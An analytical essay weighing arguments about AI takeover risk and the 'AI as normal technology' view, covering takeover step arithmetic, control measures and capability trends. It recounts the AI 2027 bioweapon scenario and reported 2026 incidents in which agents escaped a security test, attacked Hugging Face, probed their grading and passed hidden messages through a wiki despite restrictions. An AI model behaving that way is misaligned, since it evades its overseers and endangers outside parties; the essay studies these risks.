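Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written of AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at the Yale School of Management, replies in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, an October 2026 column in The Korea Times, that the United States has already tried something like it. His example is Los Alamos, the laboratory where Robert Oppenheimer, Niels Bohr, Richard Feynman and others worked on the atomic bomb. The historian Alex Wellerstein has calculated that Los Alamos accounted for 4 percent of the Manhattan Project's cost of almost $2 billion. The plants in Tennessee and Washington State that produced the uranium and plutonium accounted for 80 percent. Oppenheimer told Congress in 1945 that there would have been no bomb without scientists, but "if there had been only scientists, there also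 would be no atomic bomb".

The comparison shows that geniuses need factories, but not that intelligence made only 4 percent of the difference. Scientists and engineers elsewhere designed the plants, so Los Alamos did not do all of the project's thinking. The project also paid for several ways of enriching uranium at once, because nobody knew which would work best. A more intelligent planner might have picked the best method at the start and saved a good part of the money. And a country that built the plants but could not design a bomb would have had fissile material but no weapon.

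Who paid matters more for the question of power. A government at war backed the physicists, bought the land, hired the workers and built the plants. An AI that wanted something on that scale would have to get it by persuading, deceiving or hacking somebody, unless somebody had already put it in charge of a budget.

Mukunda also argues that AI has done well so far in coding, mathematics and weather forecasting because these fields have plenty of training data, rapid feedback and clear right and wrong answers, so a model can correct small errors before they add up to large ones. He compares two attempts to fly in 1903. Samuel Langley, the secretary of the Smithsonian Institution, had $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful as the Wright brothers'. He designed his aircraft to be stable without constant steering, but what had worked in his small models failed at full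 size, and the aircraft fell into the Potomac. The Wrights were bicycle mechanics and knew that a rider keeps an unstable machine upright by constantly correcting it. They built on that idea and tested as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel.

Curing cancer is more like Langley's problem, because it requires experiments on living bodies that take years to respond. Mukunda writes that intelligence might improve the share of experiments that succeed but cannot avoid the wait. He concludes that the power of intelligence is unlikely to keep growing, because people apply it first where feedback is fastest, leaving the problems where it is worth less. Even Amodei, he notes, wrote in 2024 that particle physicists have plenty of theories but lack the accelerator data to choose between them.

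This fits what happened in 2026, when AI's most dramatic results came in mathematics and software. It is less convincing as a forecast, partly because the speed of feedback can change. The Wrights tested small wings in a wind tunnel instead of flying each new design, and learned in weeks what might have taken years of crashes. Finding that shortcut took intelligence, and an AI might find similar ones in biology, though an equivalent test for the human body would be much harder to build.

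The pattern is also not very reassuring about danger. Mukunda includes financial markets among the fields with fast, clear feedback, and hacking belongs on the list too, since a stolen password works or fails within a second. By his reasoning, AI should become good at making money and at hacking long before it becomes good at curing cancer. Making money and hacking are two of the most direct ways to get the capital and hidden knowledge that Ball expects an AI to lack.

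### A takeover with many hard steps

Ball thinks a combination of obstacles would stop an AI from taking over the world, even if it wanted power and nobody had built safeguards aimed specifically at AI. The AI would need capital, and it would have to deal with systems that even a superintelligence could not predict, find out things that people deliberately hide, and get past many procedures in which people check what is going on. Ball doesn't claim that any one of these obstacles would be enough to stop it.

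Simple arithmetic shows why a combination can be so much harder than its parts. Suppose a takeover has ten steps, and the AI has a 70 percent chance of managing each one, given that it has managed those before:

0.7^10 ≈ 0.03, or about 3 percent

Now suppose that it can try each step up to three times, and that each try has the same 70 percent chance. It fails at a step only if all three tries fail:

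1 − 0.3^3 = 0.973 for each step, and 0.973^10 ≈ 0.76, or about 76 percent

The inputs are invented, but they show that the conclusion depends heavily on whether one failure ends the attempt. Pinker complained, in remarks quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), that arguments for AI doom throw in "one dubious assumption after another". That is a fair objection to a long argument, which fails if it depends on a false assumption. A plan can survive a failed step, however, because an AI that finds one route blocked can look for another.

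A failed step ends the plan when somebody notices it, understands it and acts. A bank might freeze the account, a DNA supplier might report a suspicious order, or a company might switch off the servers. These are safeguards, even though most of them exist to catch human criminals. Secrets are hard to discover largely because people guard them, and money is hard to get because its owners want something in return. Of the obstacles on Ball's list, only the unpredictability of complex systems limits what intelligence can do, and it hampers the defenders as well. So "many hard steps" is mainly an argument about safeguards and resources. It may still be a good argument, but it can stop holding if people remove the checks or hand over the resources, even if AI becomes no more intelligent.

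Research on specific threats also supports this view. According to *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own*, a 2026 Los Angeles Times column, Michael Vermeer and colleagues at the think tank RAND studied how nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and deliberate changes to the climate might cause human extinction. They said such threats "cannot be ruled out", but found that all three would require human action, and that even then an actor would have to overcome significant constraints. The need for human action is partly a matter of choice, since governments have kept people responsible for launching missiles and could decide otherwise.

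The best-known takeover story depends on choices of this kind. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) quotes the ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander co-wrote and the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, a superintelligent AI waits until people believe it is safe, and brings them cures for most diseases and an end to poverty. It covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons that spread quietly through major cities, triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors.

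Pinker calls most scenarios of human extinction by AI preposterous. The commenter who told Ball that running an economy is easier than forecasting rivers cites *AI 2027* to argue the opposite, because the AI in it relies on ordinary politicking, industrial construction and bioweapons. That is a fair answer to the river example. But the AI in the story gets its factories while people still trust it, so people have already done many of Ball's steps for it before it attacks.

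Another reader of the essay says that an AI would only have to be a superhuman manipulator that took power as human dictators do, but a hundred times more effectively. Some dictators started with little money and no special knowledge, and none could predict an economy, yet they got past courts, parliaments and rival generals because enough people chose to help them. But most people who want to be dictators fail, and nobody has measured whether any mind could be a hundred times better at taking power than the few who succeeded.

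Rivals might also stop an AI from taking control. In *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, a debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira, the commentator Prakash Narayanan says that AI may already be smarter than any individual person and that he expects it to begin improving itself within a year. He still puts the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero", because he thinks competition between many AIs and the need for somebody to pay for every data centre will keep any single AI from controlling the future.

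Competition could well keep one AI from beating all the others, but it gives people much less protection from AIs in general. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition itself to push people aside. Narayanan's estimate of zero chance of doom also depends on how doom is defined, since he sees a 5 percent chance that silicon will have replaced every human body by 2050.

### What Ball still worries about

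Ball does not conclude that AI is safe, and he criticises people who dismiss every risk that sounds exotic. He expects malicious people to use AI in ways that will kill, perhaps on a catastrophic scale. He doubts that AI will replace most human labour, but says he does not know what it will do to jobs. The only remedy he now supports is better measurement of the effects, which he admits is "thin gruel" for anyone worried about their livelihood. According to IT之家, Pinker too sees real dangers, including bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained AI agents, and wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight, accountability and human control. Hollis Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a mock judgement in Rand's voice, observes that Pinker and Alexander agree that the technology is dangerous and that governments should regulate it without banning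 it.

Ball's worry about malicious people using AI is hard to reconcile with confidence that AI will not take over. If a terrorist with an AI's help could cause a catastrophe, the need for experiments and unwritten knowledge is not enough to prevent one. The terrorist supplies what the AI lacks, such as hands, a bank account and a legal name, but an AI that could recruit or fool such a person would have these too. Ball could reply that killing is easier than ruling, because an attack has to work only once, while an AI in power has to keep its electricity on and its machines repaired for as long as it rules. That is a good reason to think takeover is less likely than mass murder.

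His views on alignment, the problem of making an AI reliably follow a given set of values, depend on the same argument. Ball thinks developers have already built many misaligned systems and will build more, but he expects steady improvement because customers will not give important work to an AI whose judgement they cannot trust. He sees alignment as more like a car's powertrain than its airbags, because companies have to get it working to sell the car. He rejects Yudkowsky's view that developers must get alignment right on the first try. But people can learn from a misaligned AI only if it fails to take control, so Ball's patience depends on the hard steps remaining difficult.

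Ball describes how that might change. He imagines a future model, Claude 10, that does most computer-based work better than most people and is built into so much of America's infrastructure and so many of its large organisations that life without it is hard to picture. Anthropic then trains Claude 11 on data full of evidence that people depend on Claude 10 and are less intelligent than it is. Ball says nobody knows how much harder alignment would become in that world. His case against takeover would also be weaker there, because companies and government agencies would already have given the AI money to spend, systems to run and confidential files to read, and the people meant to check its work might be relying on it to do the checking.

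## The view that AI is a normal technology

Ball imagines a country that has handed an AI its budgets and confidential files. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor argue that a change of that size would take decades and that people could refuse to make it. They set out their view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They are now expanding it into a book.

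Narayanan and Kapoor call AI normal because they think it will remain a tool that people control, and because they expect its effects to arrive only as fast as people and organisations can change. The word "normal" misleads many readers. In their essay, they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and Narayanan (2026) puts AI on the scale of the industrial revolution in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference. The view also doesn't predict that AI will stall. Interest in the essay surged when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people, but in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned that readers won over by that disappointment might not have understood the essay.

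### Capability, power and tools

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to discuss capability and power rather than intelligence, and they define power as the ability to modify one's environment. In these terms, people who fear superintelligence believe that more capable AI systems will gain power and that powerful ones will escape human control. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability is likely to rise indefinitely. They observe that people who fear superintelligence expect it to gain power whatever anyone does, and so concentrate on giving it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor want to concentrate instead on preventing it from gaining power.

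"AI as Normal Technology" argues that human power comes more from tools than from brains. People today can alter the planet's climate, yet their biology is much the same as that of people who lived before technology. Narayanan says that a visitor from the ancient past would find us superintelligent. On this account, AI is another tool, so better AI makes people more capable.

This argument is a good answer to anyone who explains human dominance by brainpower alone. But it compares people with other people, whose brains are alike, so the difference between them could only have come from tools and learning. A chimpanzee with access to human books and tools would still not get to the moon. We can't learn from the history of human technology what a better mind would do with the same tools.

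Narayanan and Kapoor go further and say that AI is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people who use AI. They grant that chess is an exception, since a person paired with a chess program can hardly do better than play its moves. But they think few real-world tasks depend as much on speed of calculation. In the few that need superhuman speed, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast part and people keep overall control.

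In many other tasks they expect a high "irreducible error", which comes from randomness in the events themselves, and they think people are already close to that limit. They therefore predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, particularly teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They also expect AI to have no meaningful advantage in persuading people to act against their own interests.

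A little arithmetic shows what irreducible error means for a forecast. One common score squares the gap between the forecaster's probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. If the event has a real chance p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is:

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Suppose a candidate has a 70 percent chance of winning and a trained forecaster says 60 percent:

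0.7 × 0.3 + 0.1² = 0.21 + 0.01 = 0.22

A perfect forecaster would say 70 percent and expect a score of 0.21, which is less than 5 percent better. More intelligence could not improve that score without more information. Someone who read the campaign's private polls and learned that the chance was really 95 percent would expect a score of about 0.05, and so would an AI with access to those polls.

The prediction about persuasion is harder to test. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that some tests in one study of dangerous AI abilities only asked people whether they believed a claim after talking to a model. In others, the most people could lose was a £20 bonus, which they gave to charity. Such tests provide little evidence about whether an AI could persuade someone to do something dangerous. The prediction also leaves out much of the help an AI would want. For example, a landlord who rents a warehouse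 to an anonymous company at a good price is acting in his own interest, whoever owns the company.

### Why they expect it to take decades

The essay divides technological change into stages. Invention produces new methods, and innovation turns them into products. People and firms then decide whether to adopt the products, whose use spreads through society over time, a process called diffusion. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gives the example of language models. They led to AI code editors, which let individuals make simple apps for themselves, and the eventual result may be software that is different for every user.

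Invention may be slower than it looks, because researchers concentrate on popular ideas. The essay cites a study of over a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. But Narayanan and Kapoor don't rely on this, and say their argument would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast.

"AI as Normal Technology" puts more weight on the difficulty of making products that work outside the laboratory. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through practice, but took more than two decades because mistakes on real roads can kill people. Testing can also mislead developers. A tool from the software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds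 of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions in testing relied partly on diagnoses that doctors had already made.

Then people have to use the product. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Electric power spread slowly for a similar reason. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central generating station, because the large gains came only after owners rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

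Technologists have been too impatient before. In the interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Mounk (2026) recalls a now-famous Silicon Valley figure pointing at a green field in 2017 and promising that robots would be building skyscrapers there in eighteen months. But the adoption figures from 2024 are old by AI standards, and most people then were using chatbots that could do little on their own.

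Narayanan offered newer evidence in his July 2026 keynote, where he distinguished an agent's accuracy from its reliability. An agent that scores 70 percent might succeed at the same tasks every time, so a company could hand those tasks over to it. But if its failures are unpredictable, the company can't trust it with any of the tasks without supervision. He and his colleagues measured both properties in models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

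His account of software engineering explains why even a very able agent may change a job less than people expect. Engineers decide what to build, write and debug the code, and then test, deliver and maintain it. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging took up only about a third of the work before AI. If AI did that third instantly and the rest stayed the same, a team would get through

1 ÷ (1 − 1/3) = 1.5

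times as much work, far short of the tenfold gain that would let a company do without most of its engineers. The calculation stops applying if AI learns to do the other two-thirds, and nobody has shown that it can't.

Slow diffusion also offers much less protection against attacks than against unemployment. Kapoor and Narayanan said so in May 2026 in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their argument about jobs but not their confidence about safety. They answered that they had never based that confidence on the argument about jobs, because an attacker can do harm without waiting for any organisation to adopt AI. Their case on misuse depends on whether a given ability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society prepares. The same must be true of an AI acting on its own, since an agent that steals a password doesn't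 have to wait for an organisation to adopt it.

### Who gets to use the tools

If people are powerful because of their tools, an AI with the same tools might be powerful too. Narayanan describes the future as a race between people who use AI and AI systems that act alone, and he thinks people can make sure their side wins.

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman made this race more concrete in 2022 by imagining two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI advisers, and one run wholly by AI. They distinguish short-term goals, where people can soon judge the work, from long-term goals such as running a company for a decade. They expect AI's advantage to be greatest on short-term work, which the human-led firm can also give to AI. Over a decade, so much depends on chance and on what other people do that a more capable chief executive may not help much.

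Very little stops an AI from using software tools itself. AI agents already write code, run programs and search the web. In July 2026 OpenAI admitted that one of its agents had broken out of a security test, got onto the internet and tried to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Cameron, 2026, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*). Factories, laboratories and bank accounts are harder for an AI to get, mainly because people own them, but they would work for an AI that had access to them.

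A chief executive who approves everything an AI recommends is in effect letting the AI run the firm, so the option of copying the AI doesn't show that a human-led firm can always match an AI-run rival. Narayanan and Kapoor recognize this problem, writing that a person who has to approve every action will usually become a rubber stamp or lose to a less careful competitor. They prefer audits, automatic shut-offs, alarms that call a person when something unusual happens, and strict limits on each system's access to data and equipment.

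The outcome then depends on whether such checking is worth its cost. If an AI does one job an hour and a person needs another hour to check it, the human-led firm takes twice as long. It may still win because mistakes are expensive, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor expect markets to favour control. But the firm spends ten hours of checking to catch each mistake if one job in ten goes wrong, and a thousand hours if one in a thousand does. Narayanan hopes that AI will become more reliable, but this would give businesses less reason to keep paying people to watch it, unless the rare mistakes are disastrous.

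Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to try an AI on minor work before trusting it with anything important. They imagine a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or robbed the shop, its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. This is a convincing answer to the fear that an AI will misunderstand its instructions. It is a much weaker answer to MIRI's fear that an AI will understand them perfectly and behave well until it has power. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception an engineering problem and note that developers can look inside a model and use other AI systems to catch it lying. How well that works is an empirical question, and they say the advantage of looking inside depends on how much developers invest in it.

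Their final defence is political. Narayanan says that if AI systems owned companies and hired and fired people, it would be a catastrophe for human dignity and democracy, even if the systems had good values. He thinks preventing this will take hard work on policy, and he objects to people who treat it as inevitable and hope that alignment will make it safe. This position is reasonable, but it means that AI will stay a tool only if people keep it one. The 2025 essay allows for this, since it presents "normal technology" as a recommendation as well as a description and a prediction.

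The recommendation is hardest to follow in the military. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their essay because much of it is secret and it needs separate treatment. However, Lermen's takeover story depends on armies installing AI because it is so useful. The risk of a lawsuit gives firms a reason to keep their checks, but an army may fear that keeping them would lose it a war.

### The reply from people who expect superintelligence

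The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, expects much faster AI progress. In a 2025 reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Alexander and the group call the disagreement "paradigmatic". The group expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years and become so capable that Narayanan and Kapoor's judgements about what AI can't do will no longer matter.

Whether these limits would still matter with better AI depends on the limit. Better AI could shorten the innovation stage, because a more general model needs less custom software around it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves note that large language models have made it fairly trivial to build a translation program. Better AI could also be more reliable. It would do less to shorten clinical trials, which Narayanan says often need thousands of people and ten to fifteen years, and a law that forbids a hospital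 to use AI would still apply. The AI Futures Project's argument is therefore stronger for limits that come from weaknesses in the models than for those that come from human bodies and institutions.

Narayanan now says that his framework is right "unless and until" some discontinuity makes AI's future effects very different from its past ones, and he names self-improvement as a possible cause. This is a large concession, because the AI Futures Project predicts such a discontinuity. But he argues that an AI could build its own successor without becoming humanlike, transforming the economy or becoming superintelligent. For instance, it might make its successors much faster and cheaper, because speed and cost are easy to measure, without making them more creative.

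Some evidence by November 2026 suggested that AI progress had sped up. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* discusses a study by the evaluation group METR, which found that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the AI Futures Project then shortened its forecasts. METR's finding covers well-specified tasks, where Narayanan also expected fast progress, so it doesn't settle whether AI is also catching up on vaguer tasks.

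*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay by a blogger who writes as oliviahelens, suggests that the theory is popular mainly because people, including the blogger, would like it to be true. The essay warns that AI may be very different from normal technology, and calls for urgent work on governance and alignment. A comforting theory can still be correct, but the warning has some force. The history of electricity can show how long factories take to reorganise, but it offers no precedent for machines escaping human control to get more resources. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, makes a related complaint about the name. Its author would see humanlike AI as another intelligent form of life, something people have not dealt with since the Neanderthals died out.

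### What Narayanan and Kapoor have changed

The agent incidents of 2026 tested the theory on AI that companies had not yet deployed. The original essay paid much less attention to AI at this stage because it held that benefits and risks come mainly from deployment. Hundreds of OpenAI agents took part in the Hugging Face attack during a test, trying to find out how they were being graded. Other agents used an old wiki to pass messages to one another despite restrictions, and some attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious code. No customer had adopted any of these agents, so slow diffusion could not have protected against them.

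Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admit in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that they paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also admit that they underplayed how uneven AI's abilities are, which led them to underestimate how quickly AI could improve in fields such as hacking.

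The second admission weakens the original argument most. Narayanan and Kapoor had relied on organisations to limit what AI could reach, and OpenAI failed to do so despite having every reason to know the danger. But they argue that known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. If so, the attack supports their claim that people can keep power from a capable system, though it also shows that people may not make the effort. They also warn that existing methods won't be enough as agents improve, and that companies will need to invest in better ones.

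They think the incidents also support their prediction that dangerous behaviour will appear gradually. The agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their tracks when the public learned of them. That is encouraging, but people can count only the incidents they discover, so the evidence would look similar if a few agents had hidden their tracks better and escaped notice.

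In July 2026, Narayanan said that language models seemed nowhere close to the great "Eureka moments" of science, though he allowed for exceptions in narrow fields and called his explanations hypotheses. He also called creativity a prime example of a task whose results are hard to verify. Three months later, an AI had solved the Navier-Stokes problem. This fits his view, which Mukunda shares, that AI improves fastest where answers are easy to check. It fits less well with his treatment of creativity, because a computer can check a proof line by line even if finding it took a highly original idea.

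In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and say they take self-improvement seriously, but they still think the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects more than capability will. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. In their first test of whether agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents wrote. They plan to repeat the test with newer models, which should show whether the gap is closing.

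They also criticise people who identify a bottleneck but don't ask how it could be removed. If clinical trials delay new medicines, for example, they want to know whether computer simulation or different rules could make testing faster. Their forecast is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, because removing bottlenecks to get the benefits also removes some of the delays that give people time to adapt.

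The two camps have come closer on what to do. Kapoor and Narayanan agree with people in AI safety that governments and companies urgently need to prevent more loss-of-control incidents, and they want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do. They still think an extra dollar achieves more if spent on controlling agents than on aligning them. They also reject the idea that a rogue agent is catastrophic in itself, and would rather identify and defend against particular dangers, such as cyberattacks and engineered diseases. That approach depends on spotting dangers in time, and they underestimated hacking.

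## How far AI ability has risen and whether a ceiling is in sight

Like Kapoor and Narayanan, other sceptics have underestimated AI. They made predictions, with dates, about what it would fail to do, and enough time has passed to check them.

### What the sceptics predicted

In his October 2026 reply to Pinker, Alexander reads him as doubting, with each new generation of models since OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019, that AI would get more intelligent. In the 2022 exchange about the trophy puzzle, which also involved the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, Pinker guessed that larger models would keep failing in such ways. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that the AIs of the day could not work out that somebody alive in the morning and the evening had been alive in the afternoon, and added, "I doubt it will improve exponentially".

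Alexander chose these examples to embarrass an opponent, and the last remark is more defensible than he makes it sound. "Exponentially" describes speed, and AI could improve enormously without doubling at regular intervals. Pinker's 2022 guess was wrong. He took a mistake made by the models of the time as a sign of a lasting limit, but one can't know whether larger models will repeat a mistake without knowing why smaller ones make it. Alexander at least had a rough theory. He told Marcus that an AI's intelligence depends on the size of the model and the amount of training data, much as an animal's depends on its number of neurons. Its predictions for the next four years were better than Pinker's.

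Kevin Kelly, founding executive editor of *Wired*, made a more systematic case in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on his blog, The Technium. He argued that every design involves trade-offs, so a "do everything" mind could not match specialised ones. That argument looks weak now that the same general-purpose models translate, write software and prove theorems.

Kelly also found no evidence that AI's abilities were growing exponentially, although the resources going into them were. When he asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil for evidence, Kurzweil answered that each new level of ability requires an exponential improvement in computing and algorithms, so the levels arrive at a steady pace. That view has held up much better. Kelly also wondered whether people might already be as intelligent as anything can be. "Why can't we be at the maximum?" he wrote, though he acknowledged that he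 could be wrong about all of his claims.

### Where ability stood in late 2026

Human ability was not the ceiling in mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the spacing of prime numbers, had gone unproved since 1859 until Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved it in November 2026. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Both versions are in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

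A month earlier, OpenAI had released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, along with many others. Mowshowitz puts the average budget at three hours of top-tier computing per problem. The Navier-Stokes result came the same autumn. According to Genewein and colleagues, the AI proved that the equations can break down after a finite time in the "forced" version of the problem, in which an outside force acts on the fluid.

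The 90 solved problems are 18 percent of the 500 on the list. Nobody knows yet whether solving the other 410 will take a better model, more than three hours, or ideas that no model of this kind will have.

The research group Epoch AI tracks ability more broadly with its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. Epoch sets the scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and 150 points to GPT-5.

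| Model | Release | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 |

Ordinary language models raised the record by about 6 points a year. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, first came out in September 2024 and have raised it by about 14 points a year. Epoch's data stop in August 2026. Its trend line reaches about 169 when extended to the start of December, and its 90 percent range for the next record-holder at that date is 165 to 175.

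The scale has no mark for the human level, so nobody can read off it when AI passed people or by how much. It does help with Kelly's question about exponential growth. Genewein and colleagues estimate how fast the inputs to AI grow by multiplying three yearly rates:

1.5 (better hardware) × 2.5 (more spending) × 3 (more efficient methods) = 11.25

They round this down to a tenfold increase in effective computing power each year. The inputs have grown exponentially while the index has risen in a straight line, much as Kurzweil told Kelly. In points, this is a diminishing return, because each further point takes more effective computing power than the one before. But points may become more valuable as scores rise. Over four years, these gains took AI from miscounting trophies to Navier-Stokes.

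One weakness of the index is that most tests need answers that somebody can mark. Epoch warns in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks where correctness is harder to verify.

### Is intelligence one quantity?

Measuring ability with a single number makes sense only if ability is roughly one thing, and Pinker and Kelly both deny that it is. Kelly compares the usual picture of intelligence to a volume dial that runs from small animals up to geniuses and beyond. He asks how anyone would order a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus on that dial. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is much less intelligent in other ways. Kelly expects AI to produce hundreds of new kinds of mind, each better than people at some things and worse at others.

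Alexander answers that abilities tend to go together. People who do well on one kind of mental test usually do well on others, a pattern that psychologists call *g* and that Pinker himself has written about. Researchers have found similar patterns in rats and across species of primates and birds. Kelly's squirrel doesn't refute this, because a general tendency can have exceptions.

For AI, Alexander relies on a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They collected the scores of 77 language models on eight standard tests, which covered general knowledge, common sense, school mathematics, programming, truthfulness and several languages. They then looked for a few underlying abilities that could reproduce the whole table of scores:

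score of a model on test *i* ≈ γᵢ₁S₁ + γᵢ₂S₂ + γᵢ₃S₃

Each S is the amount of one underlying ability that the model has, and each γ is how much test *i* draws on that ability. S₁ was close to an average of all the tests and accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variation between models. S₂ gave more weight to mathematics and coding, and S₃ to programming. The three together accounted for about 97 percent of the variation.

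Alexander describes this as a single factor that explains about 80 percent of the variation on "any benchmark". That claim is too broad for a study of eight tests, and Ruan and colleagues warn that such results depend heavily on the choice of models and tests. Still, the basic pattern is probably real. Ruan and colleagues cite another group that found a single factor accounted for 85 percent of performance on two public leaderboards, and a third group that needed three factors to reach 82 percent on a different set of tests.

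But a common factor can arise without a single underlying ability. Rich countries tend to have better roads, schools and hospitals than poor ones, so wealth would account for most of the differences between countries on all three, even though they are separate things. The common factor in AI may similarly largely reflect how much a company spent, since Ruan and colleagues found that within each family of models, S₁ rises linearly with the logarithm of the computing used in training. That is enough for Alexander's forecast, because if more training improves everything at once, it hardly matters how many separate abilities there are.

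A common factor also describes only differences between models, so it misses any ability they all lack. Suppose researchers added a ninth test on which every model scored zero. The models would not differ on it, so the 80 percent would not change and the factor would look just as general.

*On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines*, a 2017 joke paper by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues, mocks the view that intelligence has too many dimensions to compare. It argues that no machine could be larger than a person, because size has many dimensions too. Some people are tall and thin and others short and fat, and a snake can be many feet long but only a few inches high. Alexander adds that a cruise ship is still bigger than a person. He thinks words like "bigger" and "smarter" are vague in close cases but perfectly clear in extreme ones.

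The joke works because a cruise ship is longer, wider, taller and heavier than any human. Current AI is more like the snake. Alexander accepts this, but expects AI to surpass people even at its weakest skills if it keeps improving. A high average does not guarantee that those weakest skills will improve enough.

### What the tests miss

The psychologist Adam Mastroianni thinks some AI abilities will not improve at all. In *Infinite midwit*, an April 2026 essay in his newsletter Experimental History, he separates problems with clear boundaries and checkable answers, such as finding a cube root, from vague ones, such as how to live a good life. He calls the skills they need objective and subjective intelligence, and says the two are unrelated. He argues that psychologists keep finding *g*, the general factor of intelligence, because every intelligence test needs right answers and so measures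 only the objective kind.

His main example is writing. He says that models have faultless grammar but write nothing worth reading, and that this has not changed since 2022. He regularly asks the leading models to write posts in his style and finds the results too dull to reprint. He doesn't expect larger models to write better, because he thinks developers can't train for a quality they have no way to measure.

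Other evidence from late 2026 supports part of this. Mowshowitz, who expects superintelligence, still calls AIs "remarkably bad" at writing. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, he describes OpenAI's newest flagship model as having very high intelligence but very low wisdom. It solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted.

Mastroianni's explanation is weaker than his examples. Readers can say which of two pages they prefer without being able to define good writing, and developers can train a model on those preferences. This may help explain why AI prose is so bland, since the page that pleases most people at first glance wins a quick vote. If so, the obstacle is poor feedback, which developers could improve by asking better readers and giving them more time. Even a permanent weakness in essays would not limit an AI's ability at tasks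 with clear answers, such as breaking into a computer.

Some gaps in AI's ability are easy to measure. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) describes 85 visual puzzles of 17 kinds, such as counting the loops in a tangle. Three people averaged 96.1 percent. The best of six leading models, GPT-5.5, solved 9 of the 85, and on 11 of the 17 kinds it solved none. Claude Fable 5 solved only 3, although it held the record on Epoch's index. The test is small, with five puzzles of each kind, but the gap between people and models is far too large to be luck. The puzzles resemble the imaginary ninth test because they measure a skill that nearly everyone has and that a general index can miss.

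Failures like these can disappear quickly, and none of the six models was as new as GPT-6. In November 2026 Google launched Humanity's First Exam, a set of 544 elementary questions in text and pictures. One shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress by the leading models over the previous six months. The technical report, *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), found that the best five models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try. Their average was 86 percent when they had to answer consistently over repeated tries and small variations of a question.

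Even rare mistakes add up over a long job. If a model is right 97 percent of the time and its mistakes are independent, its chances of making none are:

0.97^5 ≈ 0.86 over five steps

0.97^50 ≈ 0.22 over fifty steps

A model that notices and corrects its own mistakes can do much better than this. In mathematics, for example, Lean rejects a faulty step and the model can try again.

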